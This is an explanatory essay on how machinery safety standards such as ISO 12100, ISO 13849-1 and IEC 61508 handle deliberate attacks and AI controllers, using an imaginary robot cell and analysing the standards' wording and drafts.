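# Malicious misuse and the security gap in functional safety standards

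## How machine safety standards work

Machine safety standards are technical documents on how to design machinery that does not injure the people around it. Committees of engineers write them, mostly within the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic equipment. The subjects range from surface temperatures and safe distances to the software that stops a machine. Most of this work deals with accidents, such as a relay sticking, a programmer forgetting a condition, or an operator leaning past a guard to free a jammed part.

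Machines now take many of their commands from networked software, and some from software that has learned its behaviour from data. An outsider who gets into that software may be able to make the machine move. If someone uses the software to harm people, their protection depends on how engineers divided up the machine's controls and what each standard requires engineers to plan for.

### A robot cell

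In an imaginary factory cell, a robot arm lifts metal parts out of a bin and sets them on a conveyor. A fence with a door surrounds most of the cell, and one side stays open so that workers can bring new bins. Two controllers operate the arm, and neither is meant to protect people. The AI controller, which is learned software that chooses the machine's actions, uses camera images of the bin to plan each motion. It sends the plan to the motion controller, an ordinary industrial computer that drives the arm's motors along the planned path.

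A separate safety controller does that job, using a laser scanner, a door switch and an emergency stop button. The scanner detects anyone who steps in through the open side, and the door switch shows whether the fence door is shut. The safety controller can hold the arm to a low speed while a person is near or cut the power to the motors, and it can do both without relying on the AI controller.

Engineers call the door switch an interlocking device, or interlock. It prevents dangerous machine functions under set conditions, usually for as long as a guard is open. The scanner is a type of sensitive protective equipment, which detects people or parts of their bodies and signals the control system. A speed limiter is a limiting device. An emergency stop is a function that a person triggers with a single action.

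### Hazard, risk and the three steps

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A swinging machine arm is a hazard even when the factory is empty, and a hazardous situation arises once a worker stands within reach of it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a designer has to weigh a crushed hand once in a century and a bruise every week on the same scale.

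These definitions come from a second draft of a revised ISO 12100, the general standard on machine design. Voting on the draft closed in December 2025, and the 2010 edition is still in force. The core vocabulary is stable, though. *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments* (Malm, Berger and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Finnish research centre VTT, uses the same definitions of harm, hazard and risk, taken from another current machinery standard. ISO 12100 covers only harm to people, not damage to property, the environment or domestic animals.

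Designers apply these terms in a risk assessment. The designer first defines the machine's limits, which include its intended use, the space it needs, its working life, and the misuse that is easy to predict from ordinary human behaviour. The designer then looks for hazards in every phase of the machine's life. For the robot cell, these would include a person caught between the arm and the fence, a dropped part, and an arm that starts up while a technician is inside. Finally, the designer estimates how likely and how severe each harm is and judges whether the risk needs to be reduced further.

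ISO defines the third item on that list, unexpected start-up, as any start that puts people at risk because it is unexpected. Its list of possible causes includes a start command resulting from a failure in the control system or from an external influence on it, and the danger to a technician inside the fence is the same in either case.

Where a risk is too high, the designer reduces it in three steps, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of ISO 13849-1, repeats the fixed order in which they come:

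1. Inherently safe design removes the hazard or shrinks it by changing the machine itself, without guards or protective devices. A lighter, weaker arm is an example.
2. Safeguarding puts a guard or a protective device between people and the hazards that remain. The fence, the interlocked door and the scanner belong here. Complementary measures such as the emergency stop come in at the same step.
3. Information for use covers manuals, signs and warning signals about whatever risk is left.

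This order makes sense because a hazard that has been removed cannot return when a sensor fails, while a warning sign works only if someone reads it. But a robot too weak to hurt anyone is often too weak to do its job, so much of the protection in a modern factory depends on the second step, which now relies heavily on electronics and software.

### Functional safety and the safety controller

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* (2025), a help page from a maker of industrial controls, gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A heat sensor in the windings that switches the motor off in time is functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it doesn't have to sense or respond to anything.

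Work in this field is organized around safety functions, which are functions of a machine whose failure can immediately raise the risk. In its overview slides, IEC (2022) divides each safety function into what must happen, which comes from the hazard analysis, and how reliably it must happen, which comes from the risk assessment. In the slides' example, a valve on a pressure vessel must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and the designer must also state how reliable that response has to be. Engineers often express the required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

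A safety function runs through a loop of sensor, logic and final element. In the robot cell, these are the scanner, the safety controller and a pair of heavy switches that cut the motor power. All three parts have to work. If the scanner can't detect a person, the arm will keep moving even if the safety controller works perfectly.

The standards call a safety controller the "safety-related parts of control systems" or, in some documents, a "safety-related control system". Under ISO 13849-1, these parts may be separate from the machine's ordinary controls or integral to them, and they may also do production work. The robot cell keeps them separate, which is the easier case to reason about. In either case, ISO limits the standard to the safety-related part of the control system. For the cell, the standard therefore sets detailed requirements for the scanner, the safety controller and the power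 switches, but none for the AI controller, so long as no safety function relies on it.

This division is deliberate, and it lets a factory change its planning software every month without rebuilding the evidence for its safety functions. The designer must still consider, for the machine as a whole, what happens if the AI controller moves the arm wrongly. The draft revision of ISO 12100 adds a reference to the self-evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence at the step where designers identify hazards. But the safety function is supposed to protect against a wrong move, whatever the planner does.

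IEC sorts dangerous failures of safety functions into two groups. Random hardware failures come from parts that degrade. Systematic failures are built in or introduced by people, and the examples given are wrong or incomplete specifications, software errors, human error, electromagnetic interference, maintenance and modification. The slides cite a study of 34 control-system incidents published by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Faulty specification was the primary cause in 44 percent of them, changes after commissioning in 20 percent, design and implementation in 15 percent, operation and maintenance in another 15 percent, and installation and commissioning in 6 percent. Close to two thirds of the incidents therefore stemmed from faults present before the system went into production. Deliberate attack appears neither among the examples nor in the breakdown.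 Its absence from a list of examples proves little, but the list does fairly represent the problems the field developed to address.

### Four standards and how they fit together

ISO arranges machinery safety standards in three tiers. Type-A standards give basic concepts for all machines. Type-B standards cover one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. Type-C standards set detailed requirements for a particular kind of machine and take precedence where they differ from type-A or type-B standards. ISO 12100 is a type-A standard, and ISO 13849-1 is a type-B standard.

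IEC 61508, which is outside this scheme, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, from railway signalling to gas burners. The draft third edition of its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), lists the development of further standards for particular sectors as a major aim. IEC 62061 is the machinery sector's standard within the IEC 61508 framework, according to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021).

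| Standard | Role | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Risk assessment and risk reduction for all machinery | 2010 in force; revision in late drafting or final voting in autumn 2026 |
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety of electrical and programmable systems in any industry | Second edition (2010) in force; third in late drafting or final voting in autumn 2026 |
| IEC 62061 | Safety controllers for machinery, graded by SIL | 2021, last amended in March 2026 |
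| ISO 13849-1 | Safety controllers for machinery, graded by five performance levels | Fourth edition, 2023 |

The designer of the robot cell would start from ISO 12100. If the risk assessment shows that only an automatic stop can protect a worker at the open side, that stop is a safety function, and the designer can follow either IEC 62061 or ISO 13849-1 to build it. The two standards overlap heavily. ISO 13849-1 has always applied to hydraulic and pneumatic controls as well as electrical ones, and since 2021 IEC 62061 has also applied to non-electrical technology. Few machine builders work through all of IEC 61508, but it still affects their work because ISO 13849-1 refers to its software part and suppliers sell sensors and controllers built to it.

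### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

These standards are not binding in themselves. IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use. In Europe, the standards gain legal effect indirectly.

European law lists essential health and safety requirements that every machine must meet before it goes on sale, and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, as EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025) explains. On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006. The new regulation lists the essential requirements in Annex III.

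The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards that set out in detail how to meet the directive's goals. The bodies often adopt an international text. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, adopted the text of ISO 13849-1:2023 unchanged and added an annex that matches the standard's clauses to requirements of the directive. For instance, the directive's requirement on the safety and reliability of control systems corresponds to the clauses on design, software and validation. CEN's national members had until May 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standards.

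In the last step, the European Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union. A manufacturer who follows the matching clauses then has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that the machine meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission's draft request for standards under the new regulation refers to Article 20(1) for this rule. A manufacturer may meet the same requirements another way but must then show that the alternative is good enough, which most would rather avoid. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports that both ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 have become harmonised standards.

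The presumption of conformity applies only while the standard's reference stays on the Official Journal's list, only to the requirements that the annex matches to a clause, and only within the standard's scope. The scope limit matters most for attacks.

### Threats, vulnerabilities and attacks

Security engineers use different terms to describe danger. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do damage through unauthorised access, altered or destroyed data, disclosure, or blocked service. A vulnerability is a weakness in a control system, or in its defences, that a threat can exploit. An attack is an assault on the system by an intelligent adversary. In the robot cell, a maintenance password left unchanged for years is a vulnerability, and a dismissed contractor who remembers it is the source of a threat. The attack begins when the contractor logs in and rewrites the AI controller's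 software.

Malm and colleagues compare the terms used in machine safety and security. They treat security risk as an expectation of loss, expressed as the probability that a particular threat exploits a particular vulnerability with a particular consequence. Threat and vulnerability together correspond roughly to a hazard in machine safety, though Malm and colleagues warn that the meanings are not the same. Machine safety is concerned with injuries, while security also covers stolen data, lost production and a damaged reputation.

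Security traditionally protects integrity, availability and confidentiality. Integrity, meaning that nobody has improperly altered the system, matters most for safety. An attacker who makes the safety controller disregard the scanner removes the worker's protection without any visible sign. Loss of availability is usually milder. If the attacker jams the scanner's messages, the safety controller will normally treat the missing messages as a fault and stop the arm, and the factory loses an hour's output. Malm and colleagues note exceptions where stopping is dangerous, such as stability control, ventilation and firefighting. Confidentiality matters indirectly, because a leaked safety configuration makes a later attack easier.

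According to the same paper, which draws on ISO guidance, cyberattacks target the second of the three steps of risk reduction, safeguarding, and only in rare cases inherently safe design. Software cannot make a light arm heavier, but an attacker could change a speed limit stored in a safety controller's memory.

Neither of the two standards for building machine safety controllers explains how to prevent that change. ISO 13849-1:2023 acknowledges that security problems can affect safety functions, but it provides no specific security measures and refers the reader to other documents. The current IEC 62061 does the same. Because the presumption of conformity covers only what is within a standard's scope, a manufacturer who builds the cell's safety controller exactly to ISO 13849-1 gains no legal presumption that it is protected against the contractor.

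## Reasonably foreseeable misuse and the exclusion of malice in ISO 12100

ISO 13849-1 leaves the dismissed contractor to other documents. ISO 12100 is the obvious one to check next, because a danger left out of its risk assessment is unlikely to get a safeguard later. The assessment covers only some of the people who misuse a machine, and which ones it covers depends on the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

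### The definition

ISO defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a machine in a way the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". All three drafts of the revised standard use the same wording, and ISO does not list the term among those changed since the 2010 edition.

Use of the robot cell includes operating it, cleaning it, clearing a jam and teaching the arm a new path. ISO 12100 does not define "use" as a separate term, so it is unclear whether someone who changes a stored value over the internet, and never sees the arm, is using the machine or only tampering with it.

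Reasonably foreseeable misuse must be a use that the designer did not intend. Intended use means use in accordance with the information for use, so in practice the manual determines which uses are intended. A manufacturer gains little by writing a narrow manual, because behaviour outside it can still be foreseeable misuse. ISO's term "designer" can also include a supplier, the company that builds the machine into a plant, or a user who makes a safety-relevant change. A factory that rewires its own robot cell therefore has to consider how its workers will misuse the result.

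"Readily predictable" does not set a minimum probability. It is stricter than "possible", since almost any behaviour is possible, but the behaviour does not have to be common. The term covers only human behaviour. ISO calls a broken part or a program's miscalculation a malfunction, which the designer considers separately.

Motive and legality are not part of this definition, so read literally, it could cover an easily foreseeable malicious act. ISO 12100 has no counterpart to "malevolent action", the IEC 61508 term for deliberate harm, so the argument for excluding malice needs another basis.

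### Mistakes, shortcuts and abuse

Most of the behaviour that designers plan for is not hostile. The October 2025 draft (ISO, 2025) puts unintended behaviour and foreseeable misuse under one heading. Its examples include reflexes when something goes wrong, lapses of concentration, taking the easiest way through a task, pressure to keep production going, the behaviour of children, and untrained operators disabling a safety function by accident.

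Reasonably foreseeable misuse includes both errors and deliberate choices. A technician who types 2,500 instead of 250 millimetres per second into a speed setting meant to follow the manual but made an error. A worker who reaches towards the moving arm because stopping it would take a minute has chosen to ignore the manual. The designer has to plan for both, so the distinction matters little. ISO/TR 22100-4, a 2018 technical report on machinery and cybersecurity, confirms that the ordinary risk assessment already covers foreseeable mistakes in setting a machine's parameters.

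*Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), from the European standards body CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, draws a firmer line by dividing misuse into reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse. Foreseeable misuse can be intentional, but the user acts in good faith and the behaviour is "lawful and readily predictable". Abuse is use that the manufacturer could not reasonably anticipate, or use that the person knows to be unlawful. Even a predictable act therefore counts as abuse if the person knows that it breaks the law.

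According to the guidance, manufacturers and standards writers need not take abuse into account, except in some areas, such as security. A working group wrote the non-binding guidance to bring different readings of these terms closer together, possibly as input to a revision of ISO/IEC Guide 51, the general guide to safety in standards. Its requirement of lawfulness, which automatically excludes malice, is missing from ISO 12100's definition. The exclusion therefore needs a separate argument, which ISO makes in its 2018 report.

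### The argument from crime

ISO/TR 22100-4 is guidance for machine manufacturers and contains no requirements. CEN approved ISO's text for Europe in 2020 without changing it. Clause 5 sets out why attacks lie outside ISO 12100, and the reasoning has four steps:

1. Safety law for new machines covers only their intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and so does ISO 12100.
2. Every intentional violation of a machine, such as sabotage or spying, is in effect a crime, and current safety law does not deal with such crimes.
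3. Machinery safety standards exist to support that law.
4. Sabotage and spying are therefore outside the scope of those standards too.

ISO classes cyberattacks with intentional abuse and criminal acts, and does not count attacks from outside as reasonably foreseeable misuse. However, it ends the same clause by advising manufacturers whose machines may be vulnerable to take attacks into account, particularly where an attack could affect safety. ISO 12100 does not oblige them to do so.

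ISO's claim about what the law covers is weaker than it looks. ISO quotes the European Machinery Directive of 2006 as its example, and the directive does refer to intended use and foreseeable misuse. But the quoted passage also applies the directive's safety requirements to hazards that exist "in foreseeable abnormal situations". KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a short explanation from Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, gives faults as an example of such situations. An intruder's command to a robot arm is certainly abnormal and, on a networked machine, foreseeable. Nothing in the quoted passage makes an exception for situations that a criminal creates. A manufacturer could reply that the legislators had breakdowns in mind, and that another quoted passage refers to purposes which can reasonably be foreseen. That interpretation is reasonable, but ISO presents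 the restriction as settled when it depends on how the directive is interpreted.

The step about crime has a different problem, since a criminal act can still be predictable. Shops lock their doors at night because theft is predictable. ISO itself predicts attacks on machines in the introduction to the same report, where it warns that people with criminal intent could raise speeds or forces to dangerous levels, lower the temperature in food processing until it no longer kills germs, or erase and falsify error messages.

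ISO also sorts attacks by motive and rates the relevance of each to machine safety. It rates the theft of data or know-how as not relevant. The relevance is "unlikely but possible" for attacks meant to cause economic damage or to endanger the machine or the people near it, and likely for attacks on infrastructure or people, such as terrorism. These ratings are hard to interpret, because an attack meant to endanger people is relevant to safety by definition. ISO may have confused how often an attack happens with how much it matters. Whatever the ratings mean, ISO lists the motives and methods of attackers, so it is not treating attacks as unforeseeable.

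The remaining part of this step assigns attackers to criminal law and manufacturers to safety law. Most people would accept that the attacker is to blame, but that doesn't settle what a manufacturer ought to build, just as a burglar's guilt doesn't settle whether a house should have a lock.

Elsewhere in the report, ISO gives a better reason for treating attacks separately. It describes machine safety as a rather static field and security as a moving target. The manufacturer takes most safety measures once, before the machine's first use, and workers will probably reach for jammed parts in much the same way ten years later. An attacker can study the defences and change method, and somebody may discover a weakness long after the sale. A manufacturer can therefore predict that someone will attack a networked machine, but not how. ISO adds that in security, the manufacturer, the integrator,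 the user and service companies all have to act, at any time in the machine's life.

This is a good argument for a separate security assessment that is kept up to date, and ISO agrees. It does not justify leaving attacks out of everyone's assessment. It also has nothing to do with crime, since the methods of a harmless researcher probing the same machine would keep changing just as much.

The step from law to standards has its own weakness, because a standard can support a law and still go further than the law does. ISO 12100 is also an international standard, which designers use where European law does not apply. The argument also depends on the legislation in force at the time. ISO refers to "current safety legislation", and its example in 2018 was the 2006 directive. The European Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires protection against corruption, including deliberate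 alteration. By the same reasoning, standards that support this law should cover the attacks it covers.

The argument is as strong as before in countries whose safety law has not changed, but manufacturers selling in Europe will soon be unable to rely on it.

### Four hard cases

A worker might fit a wire across the cell's door switch so that the arm keeps running with the door open. ISO 12100 still treats this as reasonably foreseeable misuse, even though the worker does it on purpose, against the manual and probably against the factory's rules. The October 2025 draft requires the designer to consider how people might defeat a safeguard and what would tempt them to. They may be tempted because it slows production, is awkward to use, or prevents a job from being done at all. The designer can make the switch hard to bridge and also remove the reason for bridging it. For maintenance with the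 door open, the draft describes a special mode in which the arm moves only under reduced risk, for instance slowly, and only while the worker holds down a control.

A dismissed employee could log in and raise the speed that the safety controller allows when someone is near the arm. A technician could make the same change by mistyping the value, which is an ordinary error, and a shift supervisor could make it to meet a production target, which is highly predictable misuse. In all three cases, the controller stores the same value and the worker at the open side faces the same fast arm. Only the employee's change counts as a criminal act, and ISO itself gives raising speeds to dangerous levels as an example of one.

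Sorting these cases by motive is of little help to the designer, because a safety controller cannot detect motive. Some protection against foreseeable misuse also works against malice. A password and a fixed upper limit in the hardware would stop the typing error and might well stop the supervisor. The fixed limit would also stop the employee, but the password may not, since the employee may know it. A designer who has only the supervisor in mind has no particular reason to provide a way to cancel one person's access on the day they leave. The questions that the exclusion of malice removes from the assessment are mostly about what someone with inside knowledge and a grudge would try next.

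The employee could also defeat the safeguard without a computer, by bridging the door switch in the hope that a former colleague gets hurt. This is the same act as in the first case, with a different motive. Under ISO's argument from crime, it falls outside ISO 12100. It also falls outside ISO/TR 22100-4, whose scope excludes the defeat of safeguards by physical manipulation. The former colleague would be protected only by whatever measures the designer had taken to stop workers in a hurry from bridging the switch.

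A remote intruder is easier to classify, because the intruder is probably not "using" the machine in any ordinary sense and ISO explicitly states that attacks from outside are not foreseeable misuse. Under the 2010 edition, as ISO reads it, the designer of the cell does not have to consider what an intruder could make the arm do. Some safeguards still protect against intruders. If a technician isolates and locks the power supply before going inside the fence, no command can start the arm, whether it comes from a faulty relay or a remote intruder.

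An AI controller that plans a motion that exceeds the speed its instructions permit is harder to classify. If nobody has misused the machine, the definition does not apply, however predictable the motion was, because it covers only human behaviour. If an operator instructed the controller to work faster, as operators can be expected to do, that instruction is foreseeable misuse and the designer should plan for its consequences. If someone has altered the controller's software, the case is the same as the intruder's.

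Where no person is at fault, the fast motion is best described as a malfunction, which ISO defines as a machine's failure to perform an intended function. Malfunctions belong in the risk assessment. Oddly, this means the assessment includes an AI controller that speeds up the arm because of a flaw in its training, but excludes the same controller if it produces the same motion because an attacker altered it. The revision of ISO 12100 partly removes this inconsistency.

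### The revision of ISO 12100

ISO's revision project began in January 2024 and has taken longer than hoped. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reported in December 2025 that the text was in its second round of enquiry after many comments and debates among member countries. It thought a final draft could follow in 2026 if all went well, but considered that very uncertain. ISO instead issued a third draft. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), a notice from an Italian technical publisher, lists 20 July 2026 as the start of the draft's twelve-week ballot, which should therefore end in mid-October.

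| Text | Attacks | AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100:2010 | Not explicitly addressed | No reference | In force |
| First draft, December 2024 | Attacks affecting safety "should" be considered, in a note | Evolving behaviour of AI | Voting ended March 2025 |
| Second draft, October 2025 | Cyber threats affecting safety "shall" be considered, in the main text | Self-evolving behaviour of AI | Voting ended December 2025 |
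| Third draft, July 2026 | Scope includes vulnerability to cyber threats; subclause on cybersecurity kept | Self-evolving behaviour of AI | Ballot opened July 2026 |

CEN's *prEN ISO 12100* (2026), the entry for the parallel European draft, shows that the draft still needs a formal vote after the enquiry. When the second draft was current, the European catalogue listed a publication date of 25 April 2027. Even on that schedule, the Machinery Regulation would start to apply three months before the revised standard appeared.

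The main change concerning attacks is in clause 4, on the strategy for risk assessment. In the first draft, from December 2024, ISO added a note that excludes misuse that is "illegal or not readily predictable human behaviour" from the scope of a risk assessment, but says designers should consider cybersecurity attacks that could affect safety. ISO uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, and notes cannot contain requirements. The draft therefore did little more than repeat the advice from 2018.

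In the October 2025 draft, ISO moved both sentences into the main text and changed "should" to "shall". The designer of the robot cell would then have to consider an intruder who reaches the safety controller, if the intrusion could affect safety. ISO still excludes illegal misuse, except for what it calls "cyber threats", a term the draft doesn't define.

Because of the "or" in the exclusion, the assessment no longer covers acts that are readily predictable but illegal, even though ISO's definition of foreseeable misuse doesn't require an act to be legal. A worker who bridges a door switch may well be breaking workplace safety law in some countries. Read strictly, clause 4 would exclude this act, yet the clause on defeating safeguards requires the designer to plan for it. ISO presumably means "illegal" in the narrower sense of malicious, but the draft doesn't say so. As written, the exclusion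 depends on laws that vary between countries, although the standard is supposed to be the same everywhere.

The exception is also uneven. The designer must consider a dismissed employee who alters a speed limit through a network connection, because that is a cyber threat, but probably need not consider the same person bridging the door switch with a piece of wire. Calling the wire a "cyber threat" would stretch the phrase a long way, even though ISO's definition of cybersecurity includes protection of the control system against unauthorised access and mentions damage to hardware.

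ISO states that a cybersecurity breach introduces no new hazards and that the designer should treat it in the risk assessment as a possible trigger of hazardous events. This is mostly right for the robot cell. The arm can crush someone against the fence whether a fault or an intruder moves it, and the designer has already listed that hazard. The draft also lists a breach as a reason a machine may fail to perform its intended function, alongside component failures, software errors and power disturbances.

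But an intruder can change how likely the known hazards are to injure someone, and in what combination they occur. The designer may have judged an accident very unlikely because the arm would have to move wrongly when the scanner had also failed, yet one person with access to both can make that happen. The draft lists reliability data and accident history among the evidence for judging how probable a hazardous event is, but neither helps much in estimating the probability of an attack that nobody has tried yet. ISO warns designers against taking a lack of past accidents as a sign of low risk. It gives no method for estimating the chance of an attack, and refers the reader to ISO/TR 22100-4 for more information on breaches.

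A designer who follows that reference to meet the new duty to consider cyber threats will reach a technical report whose fifth clause argues that attacks are outside the standard. The revision will replace two other technical reports in the same series but not this one, which ISO still lists as published and which remains in the July 2026 draft's bibliography.

### The new wording on cybersecurity and AI

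The October 2025 draft has a new, very short subclause called "Cybersecurity and protection against corruption". ISO requires designers to apply measures as layers of protection. The examples are preventing unauthorised access to hardware, software and configuration data, controlling remote access, preventing accidental changes, isolating the network, and locking ports. A closing note refers the reader to ISO/IEC 24392 for information and requirements.

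The subclause does not describe the attacker these layers must resist. A bored teenager and a well-funded intelligence service call for very different defences, and a designer could meet the wording with two weak layers or five strong ones. Some vagueness is normal in a general standard, but ISO 13849-1 at least gives designers of safety controllers performance levels to aim for, and the October subclause sets no equivalent grade for security.

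Other parts of the October draft are more specific. Designers must protect safety-related software against unauthorised changes. They must also find out where safety functions share equipment with the machine's other functions and how far an outsider could get into them. ISO considers this particularly important when the machine allows remote access. An emergency stop or any other safety function initiated at the machine must take precedence over remote commands. A remote update may not change safety-related parameters until someone has confirmed that the change is acceptable and creates no hazardous situation. These rules would help against the dismissed employee, and most would also help against a careless supplier.

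According to Certifico, the third draft keeps the subclause on cybersecurity but renumbers it. Its definition of cybersecurity now mentions the IEC 62443 series on industrial security. The bibliography lists that series and prEN 50742, a draft European standard on protection against corruption, but no longer includes ISO/IEC 24392.

ISO has been more cautious about AI. The scope of the second and third drafts covers the main implications of AI and machine learning for machine safety and includes generic measures for both AI and cyber threats. The October draft requires the designer, when setting the machine's limits, to account for any limits on the use of AI, such as the kind of data used in training. For the robot cell, that could mean recording that the AI controller was trained on images of clean metal parts under factory lighting. When looking for hazards, the designer must consider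 "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" as a reason the machine may not do what it should.

"Self-evolving" suggests software that keeps learning after delivery. Many AI controllers finish learning before the machine is sold and run unchanged until the next update. If such a controller plans a dangerous motion, it hasn't evolved, and the designer would have to treat the problem as a design or software error, which is on the same list. ISO's example is a rise in false positives, false negatives or inconsistent correlations beyond an acceptable limit. This fits a camera system that gradually starts missing people's hands. It is a weaker fit for a planner that chooses a bad path, and it hardly fits a planner that an attacker has altered. The separate entry for a cybersecurity breach describes that last case better.

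The October draft's clause on control systems lists AI as a possible cause of hazardous behaviour. It has a subclause of measures for cybersecurity but none for AI. The closest equivalent is a general requirement that control systems limit movements to safe values of range, speed and acceleration. This requirement does not depend on what causes the movement, so it applies equally to an AI controller that has drifted, one that was badly trained, and one under an intruder's control.

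## What IEC 61508 requires about malevolent action

The current editions of ISO 12100 and IEC 61508 both date from 2010. ISO 12100 does not mention attackers. IEC 61508 includes deliberate harm, which it calls malevolent action, in its clause on hazard analysis, so the common claim that it ignores attackers is wrong. However, it does not require anyone to build defences against them.

### The clauses of the 2010 edition

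The claim was fair for the first edition, from the late 1990s. Clause 7.4.2.3 of Part 1 then required designers to determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Peter Ladkin, a systems-safety specialist who worked on both of the IEC teams revising the standard, explains in *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards* (2019) why this wording was a poor fit for attacks. The standard defines foreseeable misuse roughly as common human behaviour. It is hard to describe an attack that way, because finding a weakness in digital equipment can take months or years of skilled work.

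In 2010, IEC added "malevolent or unauthorised action" to the list of circumstances in which hazards must be identified. The book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces the clause. The clause covers hazards of the "equipment under control" (the machine) and its control system. In the robot cell, these are the arm, the motion controller and the AI controller. A designer who follows IEC 61508 therefore has to ask what the arm could do to a worker if someone hostile were sending its commands.

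The added phrase also avoids two problems in ISO 12100 and its revision. It covers physical tampering as well as computer access, so it applies to a dismissed employee who bridges the door switch with wire. An action only has to be unauthorised, so the designer needn't decide whether a supervisor who raised a speed limit without permission meant harm.

The obligations after the hazard analysis are weaker. If that analysis shows that malevolent or unauthorised action is reasonably foreseeable, a "security threats analysis" should follow. Under clause 7.5.2.2, designers who have identified threats should then analyse vulnerabilities to specify security requirements. IEC uses "shall" and "should" in the same way as ISO, so both analyses are only recommended. Under the conformance clause in IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition, anyone claiming conformity must demonstrate that the system satisfies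 all relevant requirements, but can skip a recommendation without defeating the claim. Designers must therefore look for hazards that an attacker could cause, but need not work out how the attacker would get in.

Notes to both clauses refer to the IEC 62443 series for guidance. The notes are not binding, so a designer can ignore the series and still conform to IEC 61508. IEC could make the series binding by listing it among the normative references, which are documents whose content counts as part of a standard's requirements. The list in the 2025 draft contains three other parts of IEC 61508 and two general guides on safety publications, but not IEC 62443.

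The rest of the 2010 edition adds little. The scope clause excludes requirements for security policies and for the security services that a safety controller may need to carry them out. Part 2, on hardware, does not mention security. Part 3 has more than 40 pages of requirements on safety-related software, but *Cybersecurity for safety in IEC 61508-3* (Ladkin, 2019) points out that they take no explicit account of vulnerabilities in that software. An annex does require the supplier's safety manual to give details of security measures, but only if the supplier has implemented any.

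Even the mandatory part of clause 7.4.2.3 depends on what is "reasonably foreseeable". Ladkin's example is Stuxnet, the malware that reached a guarded centrifuge plant in Iran and became public in 2010. Many engineers would say that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it in 2009. Now that it exists, and others may have copied and modified it, a company with a few centrifuges might have to consider it. The company could also answer that no government would be interested in its centrifuges. The clause gives no test to decide between these answers. In the robot cell, a dismissed contractor who remembers an unchanged password is plainly foreseeable. Malware written by an intelligence service for this one model of safety controller is much less clearly foreseeable, and two competent designers could reach different conclusions and both conform.

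### The third edition

IEC circulated its draft of the third edition for voting in February 2025. Three items in the scope deal with attackers:

- Item l) requires designers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis, across all relevant phases of the system's life.
- Item m) excludes the precautions that may be necessary to stop unauthorised people from damaging functional safety.
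- Item n) excludes security policies and services, as the 2010 edition does.

Item m) in the draft is probably not new. It refers to item k), which covers an unrelated subject, but the reference should clearly be to item l). The exclusion of security policies was item m) in 2010 and is now item n), so the letters have shifted by one and nobody seems to have updated the cross-reference.

Another sentence in the draft came closer to requiring protection. It said that if a cybersecurity assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable risk, it is "essential that measures be taken" to protect functional safety in all relevant phases. But the sentence was in the scope clause, did not use "shall", and directly followed a statement that the document sets no normative requirements on malevolent action outside hazard and risk analysis. An assessor would probably have found it hard to reject a product based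 on this sentence.

IEC's scope summary for the final draft does not include the sentence, but it does include the statement before it. That statement now applies to the whole IEC 61508 series and refers to a "security risk" where the 2025 draft had "cybersecurity risk". "Security risk" is broad enough to include physical sabotage. The summary for the final draft of Part 2, on hardware, contains much the same statement. The Part 1 summary leaves out the lettered items, so it doesn't show whether l), m) and n) kept their exact wording. Its list of changes does confirm the division they describe, because it limits the security requirements to hazard and risk analysis and cites clause 7.4.2.3.

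Voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026. In mid-November the edition was still listed as in development. *Standards Development*, a web page from the industry group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected date.

### Stricter rules for process plants

IEC 61511 applies IEC 61508's approach to process plants, such as refineries and chemical works. It calls a plant's safety controller, together with its sensors and valves, a safety instrumented system. The set of standards that IEC (2026) sells still includes the 2016 edition, with an amendment from 2017.

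Clause 8.2.4 of that edition requires a security risk assessment. The assessment must describe the devices it covers, the threats that could exploit their vulnerabilities, the possible consequences and how likely they are. It must also consider the phases from design to maintenance, determine what further risk reduction the plant needs, and record the measures taken. IEC 61508 recommends a threats analysis only if the designer has already found an attack foreseeable, whereas IEC 61511 requires an assessment for every process plant. The analysis in clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508 starts from the machine and its ordinary controls, while the IEC 61511 assessment starts from the safety controller and everything connected to it.

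IEC 61511 also requires some protection. Under clause 11.2.12, the design must provide "the necessary resilience" against the risks identified. Other clauses require access protection on the interface through which engineers change programs or bypass safety functions. They also forbid engineers from forcing a safety controller's inputs or outputs while it is in service, unless procedures and access security are in place.

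Cusimano and Gale (2018), in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, explain that the security assessment became mandatory because functional safety assessments had not traditionally dealt with sabotage or hacking. They recommend a workshop method called a cyber PHA, after the process hazard analysis that plants already perform. The team takes an accident from the existing analysis, usually one that starts with a control failure or that the safety controller is meant to prevent. It works out who could cause the accident deliberately and through which weakness, scores the risk, and recommends countermeasures where the risk is too high.

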